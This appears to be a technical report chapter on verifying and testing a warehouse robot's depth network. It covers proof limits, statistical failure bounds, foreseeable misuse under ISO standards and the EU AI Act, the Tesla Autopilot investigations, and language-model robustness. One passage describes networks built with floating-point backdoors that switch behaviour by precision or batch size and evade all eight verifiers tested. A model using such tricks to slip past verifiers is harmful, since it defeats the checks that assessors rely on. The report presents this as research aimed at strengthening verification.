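The car-distance set uses five numbers as input instead of a large number of pixels. They are the requested distance to the car and four values that control the surroundings. A generator network creates an image from these numbers, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats both as one network and checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance. This method could test a depth network over a meaningful range of scenes, but the proof would hold only for images that the generator can produce. If the verifier found an estimate too far from the requested distance, the depth network might not be at fault, because the generator might have drawn the car at the wrong distance.

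### Proofs that fail on real computers

Proofs normally describe a network that calculates with exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference can make a proof false in practice. They trained ordinary networks to resist small changes in handwritten digits and colour photographs, and then looked for mistakes by a verifier that claimed to be complete:

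1. They darkened an image until the verifier only just accepted it as robust.
2. Within the permitted changes to that image, they used the verifier to find the version closest to being misclassified.
3. They altered this version at random by up to 0.0000002 of the brightness range, until rounding errors tipped the network into a different category.

The running network then misclassified an image, an error the verifier had ruled out. Different software for the same network produced different rounding errors, so Jia and Rinard had to search separately for each implementation. They had to look for images extremely close to the boundary. A camera would rarely produce such an image by chance, but an attacker who can choose the input can supply one deliberately.

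Szász and colleagues considered an attacker who supplies the network. Their attack relies on sums such as

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

The sum $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, calculated from left to right, gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which cannot represent $2^{24} + 1$. Researchers built this sum into a network that recognises handwritten digits and used the result to switch the network's behaviour. At one precision the network classified 98.11 percent of the test images correctly, and at the other 0.11 percent. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected the hidden behaviour, because each had calculated with only one of the two precisions.

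Other versions of the switch reacted to the order of addition. On one computer, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 reduced a network's accuracy from 98.11 to 0.11 percent. Every verifier detected that switch but missed a more difficult one, although the latter did not activate in any of the eight environments where Szász and colleagues ran it.

These networks were built to deceive, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary networks behave in ways their proofs rule out. The result matters most to a developer who buys a trained network from a supplier and relies on a verifier to check it.

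For a network from a trusted source, a safety margin may be enough. If a verifier proves that the estimated distance, computed exactly, is at most 1.46 metres, and the deployed network's estimate is always within two centimetres of that exact value, then the deployed estimate is at most 1.48 metres and the robot stops. The two-centimetre bound also needs a proof, because measurements on sample images do not show the worst case.

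Szász and colleagues expect that sound verifiers for deployed networks will need strong assumptions about the computer. If it always adds numbers in the same known order and precision, interval analysis can follow that exact calculation and round each bound outwards. Jia and Rinard suggest integer arithmetic, which avoids rounding in sums. The verifier would still have to model how the software converts each total back to 8 bits, which can differ between programs.

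Counterexamples near the boundary caused a related problem in the competition. In earlier years the judges accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the specification, so one verifier could earn points for proving a property and another for refuting it. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier that reported the counterexample keeps its points, but the result does not count against a verifier that reported a proof. Safety assessors have no comparable rule. Delseny and colleagues mention floating-point effects as a concern but exclude them from their analysis of certification.

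### What a clean test result proves

Where a proof is out of reach, testers can estimate the failure rate. Suppose the depth network fails on a fraction $p$ of the images it will meet in operation, and testers draw $n$ of these images independently. The probability that the network passes every test is $(1-p)^n$. If this is below 5 percent for some value of $p$, a clean result would be surprising, and testers can rule out that value with 95 percent confidence. The highest failure rate they cannot rule out satisfies

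$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is about 2.996. To show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, testers therefore need

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 29{,}955.8$$

or 29,956 tests without a failure. Each test also needs a known correct distance, so someone has to measure nearly 30,000 scenes.

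A plan that permits one failure needs about 47,400 tests to support the same claim. Testers have to choose the plan beforehand, because if they extend the test after each failure until the results pass, they will accept bad networks more than 5 percent of the time. If the developers retrain the network to correct a failure, the count starts again from zero, because training can change the network's behaviour on images it previously got right.

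This calculation does not depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels, which is its great advantage over a proof. But it cannot establish a failure rate of zero or locate the remaining failures.

### Video frames and a changed warehouse

The formula assumes independent tests, but video frames are far from independent. A camera that takes ten images per second records 29,956 images in about 50 minutes. If a worker in a dark jacket stands in front of the robot for ten seconds, the camera takes 100 nearly identical images, and the network probably gets all of them right or all of them wrong.

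In the extreme case, the system either succeeds on all 100 images of a scene or fails on all of them, so the 50 minutes contain only about 300 independent tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 1 percent, which is 100 times higher than if every image were independent. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the testers would need 29,956 separate scenes, or 83 hours of recordings at ten seconds each. Even these scenes would not be fully independent if they showed the same few workers in the same warehouse.

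The scene is also a more useful unit for safety than the image, because the robot can tolerate one wrong image but not a series long enough to use up its braking distance. Testers can count a scene as failed if the robot does not stop in time, and then apply the formula to scenes.

The limit also applies only to the conditions from which the testers drew their sample. Suppose 1 percent of the 29,956 images were dim, and all the tests passed. A network that fails on one dim image in 200, and on no others, fails on one image in 20,000 overall, which is too rare for the tests to rule out. If the robot moves to a warehouse where 20 percent of images are dim, the same network fails on one image in 1,000. In general, if no kind of image becomes more than $k$ times as common, the limit rises at most $k$-fold. The tests set no limit for images that could not occur in the original sample, such as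 images of smoke in a warehouse that never had any.

### Weighting regions by expected use

Testers can reduce this problem by keeping separate results for different regions of the input space. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, base their estimate on an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. In outline, the probability that the network misclassifies a random input is

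$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_i w_i \lambda_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of operation that falls in region $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the share of inputs in that region that the network gets wrong. Pai's formula for the failure of a learned component adds up single inputs in the same way, but nobody can test every input. Dong and colleagues use evidence of local robustness to estimate the failure rates within small regions.

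With three large regions, a calculation for the robot could look like this:

| Region | Share of use | Clean tests | Upper limit in region | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody near | 95 percent | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 in a million |
| Worker near, bright | 4.9 percent | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.9 in a million |
| Worker near, dim | 0.1 percent | 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 in a million |

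The total is about 24 failures in a million images. The dim region accounts for 41 percent of that, though the robot spends only a thousandth of its time there. Another 2,700 tests in that region without a failure would lower the total to about 15 in a million, while the same number of tests with nobody near would hardly change it. If the robot moves to a darker warehouse, the developers can recalculate the total using the new share of time spent in each region, without repeating the tests, as long as the images within each region are still of the same kind.

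Each of the three limits has a 5 percent chance of being too low, so the total has a guaranteed confidence of only 85 percent. To guarantee 95 percent for the total, the testers would have to use a stricter limit in each region, which requires about 37 percent more tests.

Dong and colleagues argue that a proportion of failures is more useful than a verifier's yes-or-no answer. Almost any realistic network has some misclassified image near a correctly classified one, and a verifier's "false" does not show whether such images are common or extremely rare. Some risk is also acceptable in practical applications. The argument is good when inputs arise by chance, but weaker when an attacker chooses them, because the attacker needs only one rare failure. Even a small proportion of failures also violates the strict definition, which permits none.

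The estimate also depends on the operational profile, which developers have to guess before the robot enters service. Dong and colleagues suggest monitoring the key quantities during operation. If dim images turn out to be ten times as common as expected, the developers can correct the estimate, but the robot will already have been operating under the wrong estimate.

### Obstacle detection for freight trains

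*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) applies statistical testing to a complete safety function, in which cameras and neural networks detect obstacles ahead of a freight train with no staff on board. As in the warehouse robot, only the perception uses machine learning, while conventional software controls the train.

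The target was a hazard rate below $10^{-7}$ per hour. Demonstrating this through driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, by the formula for clean tests, or more than 3,400 years for a single train. Peleska and colleagues instead calculated the rate from the errors of the components.

Peleska and colleagues first analysed the network's internal structure to divide all possible images into equivalence classes. The tiny network with two ReLUs shows how such a division can arise. The on and off states of its ReLUs split the inputs into four groups, and the network applies a single formula within each group. Peleska and colleagues then used statistical tests to estimate the remaining probability of error, with an upper confidence limit. They argue that tests based on these classes cover the trained network comprehensively, whereas tests that ignore its structure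 cannot show such coverage.

This is a stronger basis than neuron coverage because it leads to an error probability that a safety case can use. But as with feature-space coverage, the classes could group a worker in dark clothes with dark shelving, so that a test of one counts for both.

The overall design uses three detection modules, each with two channels, and accepts a result only if all three modules agree. Otherwise the train goes into a safe state. Peleska and colleagues calculate that this design keeps the hazard rate below the target for trains travelling at up to 120 kilometres per hour, even if every module relies on cameras. They found no published failure rates for camera-based detection at higher speeds, and they consider driverless high-speed passenger trains impossible to certify with present methods.

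The result depends heavily on the assumption that the modules fail independently. Suppose each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion cases. If 1 percent of each module's misses have a shared cause, such as fog, all three miss about one obstacle in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often. Cameras that view the same scene and use networks trained on similar images could easily share some causes of failure. Peleska and colleagues note that adding units based on other technologies, such as radar, can reduce the hazard rate further, and radar is less likely to fail in the same fog.

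### Sampling inside verifiers and comparing networks

Some recent verifiers combine proof with sampling. NNV, which came fifth in the main part of the 2026 competition, can use a statistical method, conformal prediction, on networks that are too large for its exact calculations. The basic idea is simple. A developer creates 9,999 random variations of one image, runs the depth network on all of them and records the largest estimated distance, for example 1.43 metres. Another variation drawn in the same way is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 10,000. The chance that it exceeds 1.43 metres is therefore at most one in 10,000:

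$$P(\text{next} > \text{largest of } n) \le \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The calculation doesn't require limits on individual neurons, so it works for networks of any size. It also doesn't require an independent correct distance for each variation, provided the developers know that the variations don't change the true distance. But the probability is an average over all the samples the developers might have drawn, and a particular sample can be unrepresentative. An attacker who searches for the worst variation could also find one that random sampling would almost never produce.

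The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe properties that involve several networks at once. After updating a depth network or converting it to 8-bit arithmetic, developers could ask a verifier to prove that the old and new versions differ by at most two centimetres on every image in a region. They would not need to measure any true distances, but the proof would not rule out errors that the new network inherits from the old one.

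## How reasonably foreseeable misuse enters the specification

Proofs and failure estimates both apply to a chosen set of inputs. Under the strict definition of robustness, that set must include the inputs that reasonably foreseeable misuse produces. The developers therefore have to predict what people will do with the robot before they can specify which images the depth network must handle.

### Four definitions

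ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to deal with safety in standards, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The definition covers all kinds of users, including children and elderly people. ISO 12100, the basic standard for the safety of machinery, uses the same definition with "designer" instead of "supplier". Its examples include carelessness, reflexes when something goes wrong, taking the easiest way to finish a task, and pressure to keep a machine running.

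ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards in road vehicles that arise even though nothing has broken, for instance because a camera system cannot cope with low sun. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe SOTIF as filling a gap in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. The hazard analysis in ISO 26262 covers only failures of electrical and electronic parts, but a driver can misuse a car in which every part works. ISO 21448 defines misuse as use that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend, but excludes deliberate alterations of the system and use meant to cause harm.

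Article 3(13) of the EU's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of an AI system that is not in line with its intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

| Text | Whose intention counts | What has to be predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 | The supplier's | Human behaviour |
| ISO 12100 | The designer's | Human behaviour |
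| ISO 21448 | The manufacturer's or service provider's | Human behaviour, without alterations or intent to harm |
| AI Act | The provider's, as expressed in the intended purpose | Human behaviour or interaction with other systems |

The Act's reference to other systems widens the analysis. Suppose the warehouse buys a second make of robot, whose infrared lamps wash out the first robot's camera images. It is hard to find human misuse under Guide 51, because nobody has treated the first robot carelessly, but the Act might require the first robot's provider to consider such interference.

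Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's promotional and sales materials and statements as well as the instructions and technical documentation. If a robot's manual forbids riding on it but an advertisement shows a worker doing so, the provider would struggle to call riding misuse.

### Article 9 and its dates

Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. Article 9(2)(b) requires them to estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 9(2)(c) adds risks found through monitoring after the system is on the market.

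Article 9 requires providers to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and it covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A robot that fails to recognise one taped camera in 1,000 might satisfy Article 9, depending on how often people tape cameras and what happens after a failure, but it would not be robust in the strict sense.

The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

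If the duties apply to a warehouse robot at all, it would fall into the group with the later date, which includes machinery according to the National Law Review. But AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the provisional agreement of May 2026 exempted AI in machinery from regulation under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. A wiki's account of a provisional agreement is weak evidence about the final law, so the manufacturer would have to check the amended text. Even with an exemption, the manufacturer would still have to assess misuse, because EU machinery law separately requires it.

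Manufacturers that already manage risks under another EU law may combine that work with the process in Article 9. The European Commission is to issue guidelines on this provision, according to a timeline by the privacy think tank FPF (2026).

### Error, abuse and attack

Several other things can go wrong between people and a robot, and engineers treat them differently:

| Category | What defines it | Example |
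|---|---|---|
| User error | Someone means to use the robot correctly but makes a mistake | A worker presses "resume" instead of "stop" |
| Foreseeable misuse | Someone predictably uses the robot in a way its supplier did not intend | A worker sits on it to save a walk |
| Use outside the ODD | The conditions are outside the stated ranges, whatever anyone intended | Smoke drifts into the aisle |
| Deliberate abuse | A user wants to cause damage or injury | An employee sends the robot towards a rival |
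| Third-party attack | An outsider exploits a weakness | An intruder feeds false images to the network |

The categories overlap. ISO 12100 counts carelessness as a source of foreseeable misuse, so foreseeable misuse includes many user errors. Use outside the ODD is defined by the operating conditions rather than by the user's behavior, so it can occur with any of the other categories.

Definitions differ on whether motive matters. Guide 51 requires only that the behaviour be predictable, so read literally it could include sabotage by an angry employee. ISO 21448 excludes sabotage. Mohseni and colleagues also treat external factors that intentionally exploit a vulnerability as a matter of security rather than safety.

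It makes sense to separate foreseeable misuse from deliberate attack. Engineers can observe how often hurried workers cut corners and use that frequency in a risk calculation, but attackers change tactics when the defences change, so past frequencies are a poor guide to the next attempt.

The network, however, receives only pixels. Tape over a camera produces the same image whether a hurried worker or a saboteur put it there, and the robot should stop in both cases. The category of reasonably foreseeable misuse helps developers decide how hard to search for dangerous inputs and who is responsible for them, but it rarely changes the right output.

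### Four cases in the warehouse

A worker who covers a camera because the robot keeps halting for no reason acts deliberately, but only to get the deliveries done, a motive that ISO 12100 lists. Covering the camera is clearly foreseeable under the test in ISO 14119, a machinery standard on interlocks (devices that stop a machine when someone opens a guard). Designers have to consider whether people could defeat an interlock by hand or with readily available objects, such as adhesive tape, and what they would gain by it. This test is more practical than the exclusion of deliberate alterations in ISO 21448, which might seem to rule the case out but belongs to a standard for road vehicles.

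Riding on the robot is foreseeable under all four definitions. The robot has a flat top, moves at walking pace and is often going where the worker wants to go.

Running the robot outdoors is outside the ODD, and whether it is foreseeable depends on the site. Someone will probably send the robot across a yard between two warehouse buildings, but hardly anyone will take it outside if the only way out is a staircase. Daylight is usually far above the network's limit of 1,000 lux and a dark yard is below its minimum of 100, so a light sensor would detect most trips. At dusk, however, the light in the yard passes through the permitted range, and the sensor would not detect that the robot had left the building.

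The hardest case is a worker whose jacket carries a pattern made to deceive neural networks. If the worker wears it as a joke, they neither intend harm nor alter the robot, so ISO 21448 does not clearly exclude it. Mohseni and colleagues would probably call it a security problem, since somebody designed the pattern to exploit a weakness. If a clothing company printed a similar pattern without knowing its effect, it would be neither misuse nor an attack. In each case, the network still has to judge the worker's distance correctly, because the image lies within the robot's component-level domain, which includes workers on foot and does not specify their clothing.

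### From a task to a requirement

Engineers can derive requirements for misuse, such as the taped camera, much as they do for other hazards, by starting with what people are trying to do.

In a task analysis, the analysts list the tasks that people perform around the robot, such as loading it, charging it, cleaning its lenses and restarting it after a stop. For each task, they ask what the worker wants and what the robot makes difficult. Suppose the network falsely detects a nearby obstacle in one image out of 10,000, and each false detection stops the robot. At ten images per second, the robot takes 288,000 images in an eight-hour shift and stops needlessly about 29 times. If a worker needs two minutes to walk over and restart it each time, the stops waste almost an hour per shift. An error rate of 0.01 percent is therefore enough to give workers a strong reason to interfere with the robot.

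**Guide words.** The analysts then take one step of the task and vary it with a fixed list of words. The technique comes from hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, which chemical engineers developed for process plants. For the step "check the aisle, then press restart", the results could include:

| Guide word | Possible behaviour |
|---|---|
| No | The worker presses restart without checking |
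| Early | The worker presses restart while someone is still in the aisle |
| More | The worker keeps pressing until the robot moves |
| As well as | The worker also covers the camera that caused the stop |
| Other than | The worker pushes the robot past the obstacle by hand |

A guide word gives only a fragment of a misuse scenario, so the analysts expand it into a specific one. For example, loose plastic film hangs from a pallet and keeps triggering the left camera. A worker covers the camera with parcel tape and forgets to remove the tape at the end of the shift.

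The analysts work out what the network receives when there is tape over the camera. Black tape gives an almost uniformly dark image. Brown parcel tape lets through some blurred light, while clear tape may soften the picture only slightly. A strip that peels off at one end covers part of the image and moves as the robot drives. The developers can photograph all of these cases and should also record the distances the network gives, because it might give the same distances for a dark image as for a dark, empty aisle.

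**Hazard.** If it does, the robot can turn left into a worker whom no other camera sees.

The component-level domain allows dirt to cover up to 2 percent of the image, so the developers can use the same limit. If anything covers more than that, the component must signal within three images that it has no usable depth image, and the robot must stop. The robot's braking margin allows for the three-image delay. The robot must not restart until every camera provides a usable image again.

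The taped images now belong to $X$, and $A(x)$ for each of them contains only the signal that there is no usable depth image. The requirement also exposes a weakness in the robot's dirt detector, which relies on the rest of the image moving. Nothing in the image moves when opaque tape blocks the view or before a restart, so the developers need another check, such as comparing the darkness of the image with the light sensor's reading.

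Like any list of conditions, the analysis can miss something. Guide words prompt people to imagine behaviour, but a group of engineers who have never worked a night shift may not think of the film on the pallet. Watching the work and reading records of earlier stops can fill some of the gaps. (For general-purpose language models, the range of possible uses is so wide that even listing the tasks becomes difficult.)

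### Choosing a treatment

Developers can respond to a misuse scenario by requiring a correct output, detecting the situation and falling back to a safe action, designing the misuse out, or warning people. IEC 61508 ranks inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 repeats this order. TR 5469 covers AI only as part of a protective device, so it offers no method for using AI in the design or information steps.

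Requiring a correct output makes sense when the image still contains the necessary information. If workers overload the robot on one side, the camera tilts, but a worker in front of it is still visible. The developers can add tilted images to the training and test data and require the usual accuracy up to the greatest tilt that the suspension allows. If opaque tape covers the lens, the image no longer contains that information, so the developers can only require the robot to detect the obstruction and stop.

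Some misuse is easier to design out. A sloping top makes the robot uncomfortable to sit on, though it also makes it worse at carrying boxes. A camera behind a narrow slot is harder to tape over. For the hanging film, the best solution could be to wrap the pallets properly, which removes the worker's reason for using the tape. Reducing unnecessary stops has the same effect, so it contributes to safety as well as convenience.

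Warnings are the weakest treatment for foreseeable misuse. The worker on the robot has probably already ignored an instruction, so a second sticker is unlikely to help. A warning works better if it appears when someone misuses the product and if ignoring it has a consequence, such as the robot not moving.

A treatment can also provoke new misuse. If a domain monitor often stopped the robot for ordinary images, people would be much more tempted to cover the cameras or disable the stop function entirely.

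### Misuse that leaves the images unchanged

ISO 21448 divides foreseeable misuse into direct and indirect misuse. Direct misuse can cause the system to behave dangerously. For instance, a driver might switch on a motorway assistant in a town, where there are junctions and cyclists that its designers did not plan for. Indirect misuse makes people less able to prevent harm, or makes the harm worse, without causing the system to behave dangerously. For example, a driver might stop watching the road while the assistant steers.

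For the warehouse, a simple model separates the two contributions:

$$P(\text{collision}) = P(\text{robot fails to stop}) \times P(\text{worker fails to step aside} \mid \text{robot fails to stop})$$

Suppose the robot fails to stop in one encounter out of 10,000, and an attentive worker fails to step aside in one out of 100 such cases. They then collide once in a million encounters. After months without an incident, workers begin to wear headphones and cross in front of the robot without looking. If they now fail to step aside half the time, collisions occur once in 20,000 encounters, 50 times as often. The network has not changed, and neither have its images, because a worker who is not paying attention can look just like one who is. To restore the old level of risk, the robot could fail to stop no more than once in 500,000 encounters.

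Riding can have a similar effect. The robot may stop if the rider's legs hang in front of a camera, but the images stay the same if the rider tucks them up. Suppose the robot and its full load weigh 400 kilograms and an 80-kilogram worker climbs on. With the same braking force, the braking distance grows from 80 to 96 centimetres, so the rule to stop at 1.5 metres leaves less margin than the developers planned, and even a correct stop could throw the rider off.

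Adding misuse to the input space $X$ of the depth network therefore does not address purely indirect misuse. The network could satisfy the strict definition for every image, and collisions would still increase. The developers have to deal with indirect misuse elsewhere, by requiring a lower failure rate, changing the brakes or adding a component that detects the behaviour. A component that checks whether the driver is watching the road takes the driver's behaviour as input, so its input space includes sunglasses, hats and a covered camera, even though these do not affect the depth network.

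### Driver inattention with Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a driver assistance system, so the driver has to supervise it constantly. In August 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating 11 incidents involving Teslas using Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) closed the investigation in April 2024, after the agency examined 956 crashes.

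NHTSA set aside 489 of these, for example because data were missing or another vehicle was at fault. It sorted the other 467 into three groups, which roughly match the distinctions above:

| Crashes | Number | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something that an attentive driver could have responded to | 211 | Indirect misuse |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 | Use outside the recommended conditions |
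| The driver cancelled Autosteer without meaning to, and the car left the road | 111 | User error |

The most detailed evidence concerns the frontal crashes, which killed 14 people. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA measured how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of them. In 59 cases it was at least five seconds, in which a car travelling at 110 kilometres per hour covers about 150 metres. In 19 of those 59, it was ten seconds or more. NHTSA also analysed 135 incidents and found that drivers did not brake, or braked less than a second before the crash, in 82 percent of them. In 78 percent, drivers did not steer or steered less than a second before the crash.

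These drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for driver engagement even though they were not watching the road well enough. More repeatable outputs from the monitor would not have helped, because its specification treated something other than attention as proof of attention.

NHTSA also blamed design choices that encouraged the misuse. Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched Autosteer off when the driver overcame it, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. Competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, while competitors preferred words such as "assist". It concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that required very little of the driver.

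The figures do not show how often drivers misuse Autopilot, or whether the cars would have crashed less without it. They cover only crashes, so they leave out drivers who intervened in time. Tesla also receives data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA therefore relied on the circumstances of the crashes rather than a simple comparison of rates. Those circumstances are enough to support its narrower finding that foreseeable misuse played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

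In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that in certain circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", and that Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but acted to resolve the investigation. The remedy was a software update with more prominent visual alerts, simpler ways to switch Autosteer on and off, extra checks outside motorways, and suspension of Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. These measures all concern the driver and do not change how the car recognises a parked fire engine, which fits a case of indirect misuse.

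NHTSA soon doubted that the remedy was adequate and opened a new inquiry in April 2024 after 20 crashes of updated vehicles, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). The owner had to opt in to part of the remedy, and the driver could easily reverse it. In tests with the cabin camera obscured, NHTSA found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began, as PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported. That test is direct evidence of a gap, whereas the 20 crashes alone prove little because nobody would expect an update to prevent every crash. By January 2026, 98.8 percent of the vehicles had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention.

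In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot, with about $243 million at stake. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports these details and warns against applying findings about Autopilot to Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable assistance system, which also requires supervision.

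Drivers have nevertheless behaved similarly with FSD. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported that in September 2026 US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act on foreseeable misuse, citing 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. The main monitor is now a cabin camera. According to Digital Trends, Tesla's manual says that this monitoring does not activate when the camera is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Tesla has thus identified several ordinary inputs that its monitor cannot handle.

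On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, based on partly redacted federal records. A record that a system was engaged does not show that it caused the crash or that the driver misused it.

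### Who decides what is foreseeable

The provider first decides which misuses are reasonably foreseeable, since it writes the instructions and the risk analysis. This is sensible because the provider knows the product best, but the provider also benefits from keeping the list short. Regulators and courts can later disagree, as they did with Tesla. For the robot, an independent assessor and some of the warehouse's workers could review the list before the robot enters service, when changing the design would cost less than a later recall.

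Providers can object that regulators and courts judge with hindsight, since people who know how an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. If every misuse that occurred counted as foreseeable, the word "reasonably" would have no meaning. A dated record of the scenarios developers considered, with their reasons for dismissing some of them, would help regulators and courts see what the developers could have known at the time. However, it would also give developers a reason to leave anything embarrassing out of the record. The definitions limit this temptation because foreseeability depends on what is predictable, not on what a particular company predicted.

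In the Autopilot case, the hindsight objection has some force for the earliest crashes but much less for the later ones. Of the 211 frontal crashes, 68 happened between August 2022 and August 2023, after NHTSA had been investigating for a year. By then, it was foreseeable that some drivers would stop paying attention.

New evidence can therefore enlarge the input space after deployment. If workers in one warehouse discover that a sheet of silver foil stops the robot from halting, images of foil belong in $X$ for every later claim about the same model. A network that satisfied the strict definition before the discovery may fail it afterwards, even though its parameters have not changed. A claim of robustness should therefore state the date of its misuse analysis. Article 9(2)(c) similarly requires the evaluation of risks found through monitoring.

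An attack on a neural network is not reasonably foreseeable misuse merely because developers know of it from a published paper. The definitions concern predictable behaviour, and a paper shows only that an attack is possible. If every published attack counted as misuse, $X$ would include inputs that only an expert with access to the network's parameters could produce, and that no warehouse worker has reason to produce.

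The test from ISO 14119 is a better way to decide whether an attack counts as foreseeable misuse. The test is whether people can do it with readily available objects and gain something from it. An attack that requires access to the robot's computer remains a security problem, but a trick that anyone can copy in a minute is foreseeable misuse. According to Digital Trends, Tesla owners have reportedly fooled the cabin camera with plastic doll heads. This is technically an attack on a learned component, but the attacker is the user, who needs only a toy and does it for convenience. Now that the trick is public, developers of driver monitors should include doll heads in their tests.

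## Whether the definition can apply to language models

Every part of the strict definition is harder to state for a general-purpose language model than for a depth network. A depth network takes one kind of image and does one job, so its developers can at least begin to list the conditions it will operate in and the ways people will misuse it. A general-purpose language model accepts any text and returns text, and people use it for purposes its developers never considered.

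### No natural list of attributes

The number of possible inputs is not the main difficulty. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and accepts 100,000 of them at once, it has

$$100{,}000^{100{,}000} = 10^{500{,}000}$$

possible inputs of full length. That is fewer than the black-and-white images the depth network could receive. But engineers can describe those images with attributes such as light, speed and dirt, which have physical limits and which sensors can often measure.

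Text has no such attributes. Developers could list its length, language, topic and tone, but someone else could draw up a different, equally sensible list. *perturber* (2026) describes a program that changes a text without changing its meaning, for example by doubling spaces, breaking lines at a fixed width or turning numbered lists into bullet points. Tests could cover every change the program makes and still miss sarcasm, regional slang and the effect of earlier messages in a conversation.

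Developers also lack a useful measure of distance between texts. "The brakes are now working" and "The brakes are not working" differ by one letter but need opposite responses. "It keeps rolling after I let go of the lever" shares almost no words with the second sentence, yet may describe the same fault. A model that was locally robust to one-letter changes would have to treat the first two reports alike, and developers could not infer from that robustness how it handles the third.

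### Many acceptable answers

Suppose a worker asks how often to check a robot's brakes, and the manual specifies monthly checks. "Monthly", "once a month" and "every month, and after any collision" could all be acceptable answers. Nobody can list every acceptable wording, so the set of acceptable outputs $A(x)$ has to be defined by meaning. Repeatability also has to be judged by meaning, since two runs rarely need to produce the same words.

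One test for sameness of meaning is whether each answer follows from the other. "Monthly" and "once a month" pass. "Monthly" and "every month, and after any collision" fail because the second adds a requirement, even if the developers would accept it. A model that mentions collisions on only some runs can therefore give acceptable answers every time without being repeatable.

A looser test could require only that two answers be similar, but small differences can add up. A judge might accept "every month" as similar to "every four or five weeks", "every four or five weeks" as similar to "about every five weeks", and "about every five weeks" as similar to "every six weeks", even though "every month" and "every six weeks" would put the robot on different maintenance schedules.

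Testers often use another language model to judge thousands of answers, so the test oracle is itself a learned component. In *Tampered ML* (2026), model judges compared original research designs with tampered versions, and they often picked the original when the two were shown in one order but not in the other.

### Reworded and reordered questions

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that trivial formatting changes could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The models they tested are long out of date. In more recent experiments, average scores often stay fairly steady even though many individual answers change.

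In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models factual and mathematical questions in several wordings, with random sampling turned off. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points. But for up to 23 percent of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the majority result across the wordings. In up to 47 percent of the sets of wordings, at least two wordings led to different results.

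Some of the rewordings may have changed the question. People who checked about 1,250 pairs judged that 92 to 98 percent had exactly the same meaning. If 8 percent of rewordings changed the meaning and each question had five rewordings, about a third of the sets would contain at least one altered question. A stricter check did not change the conclusions, but the 23 percent figure is more reliable than the 47 percent one because a single rewording that changes the meaning rarely changes a majority.

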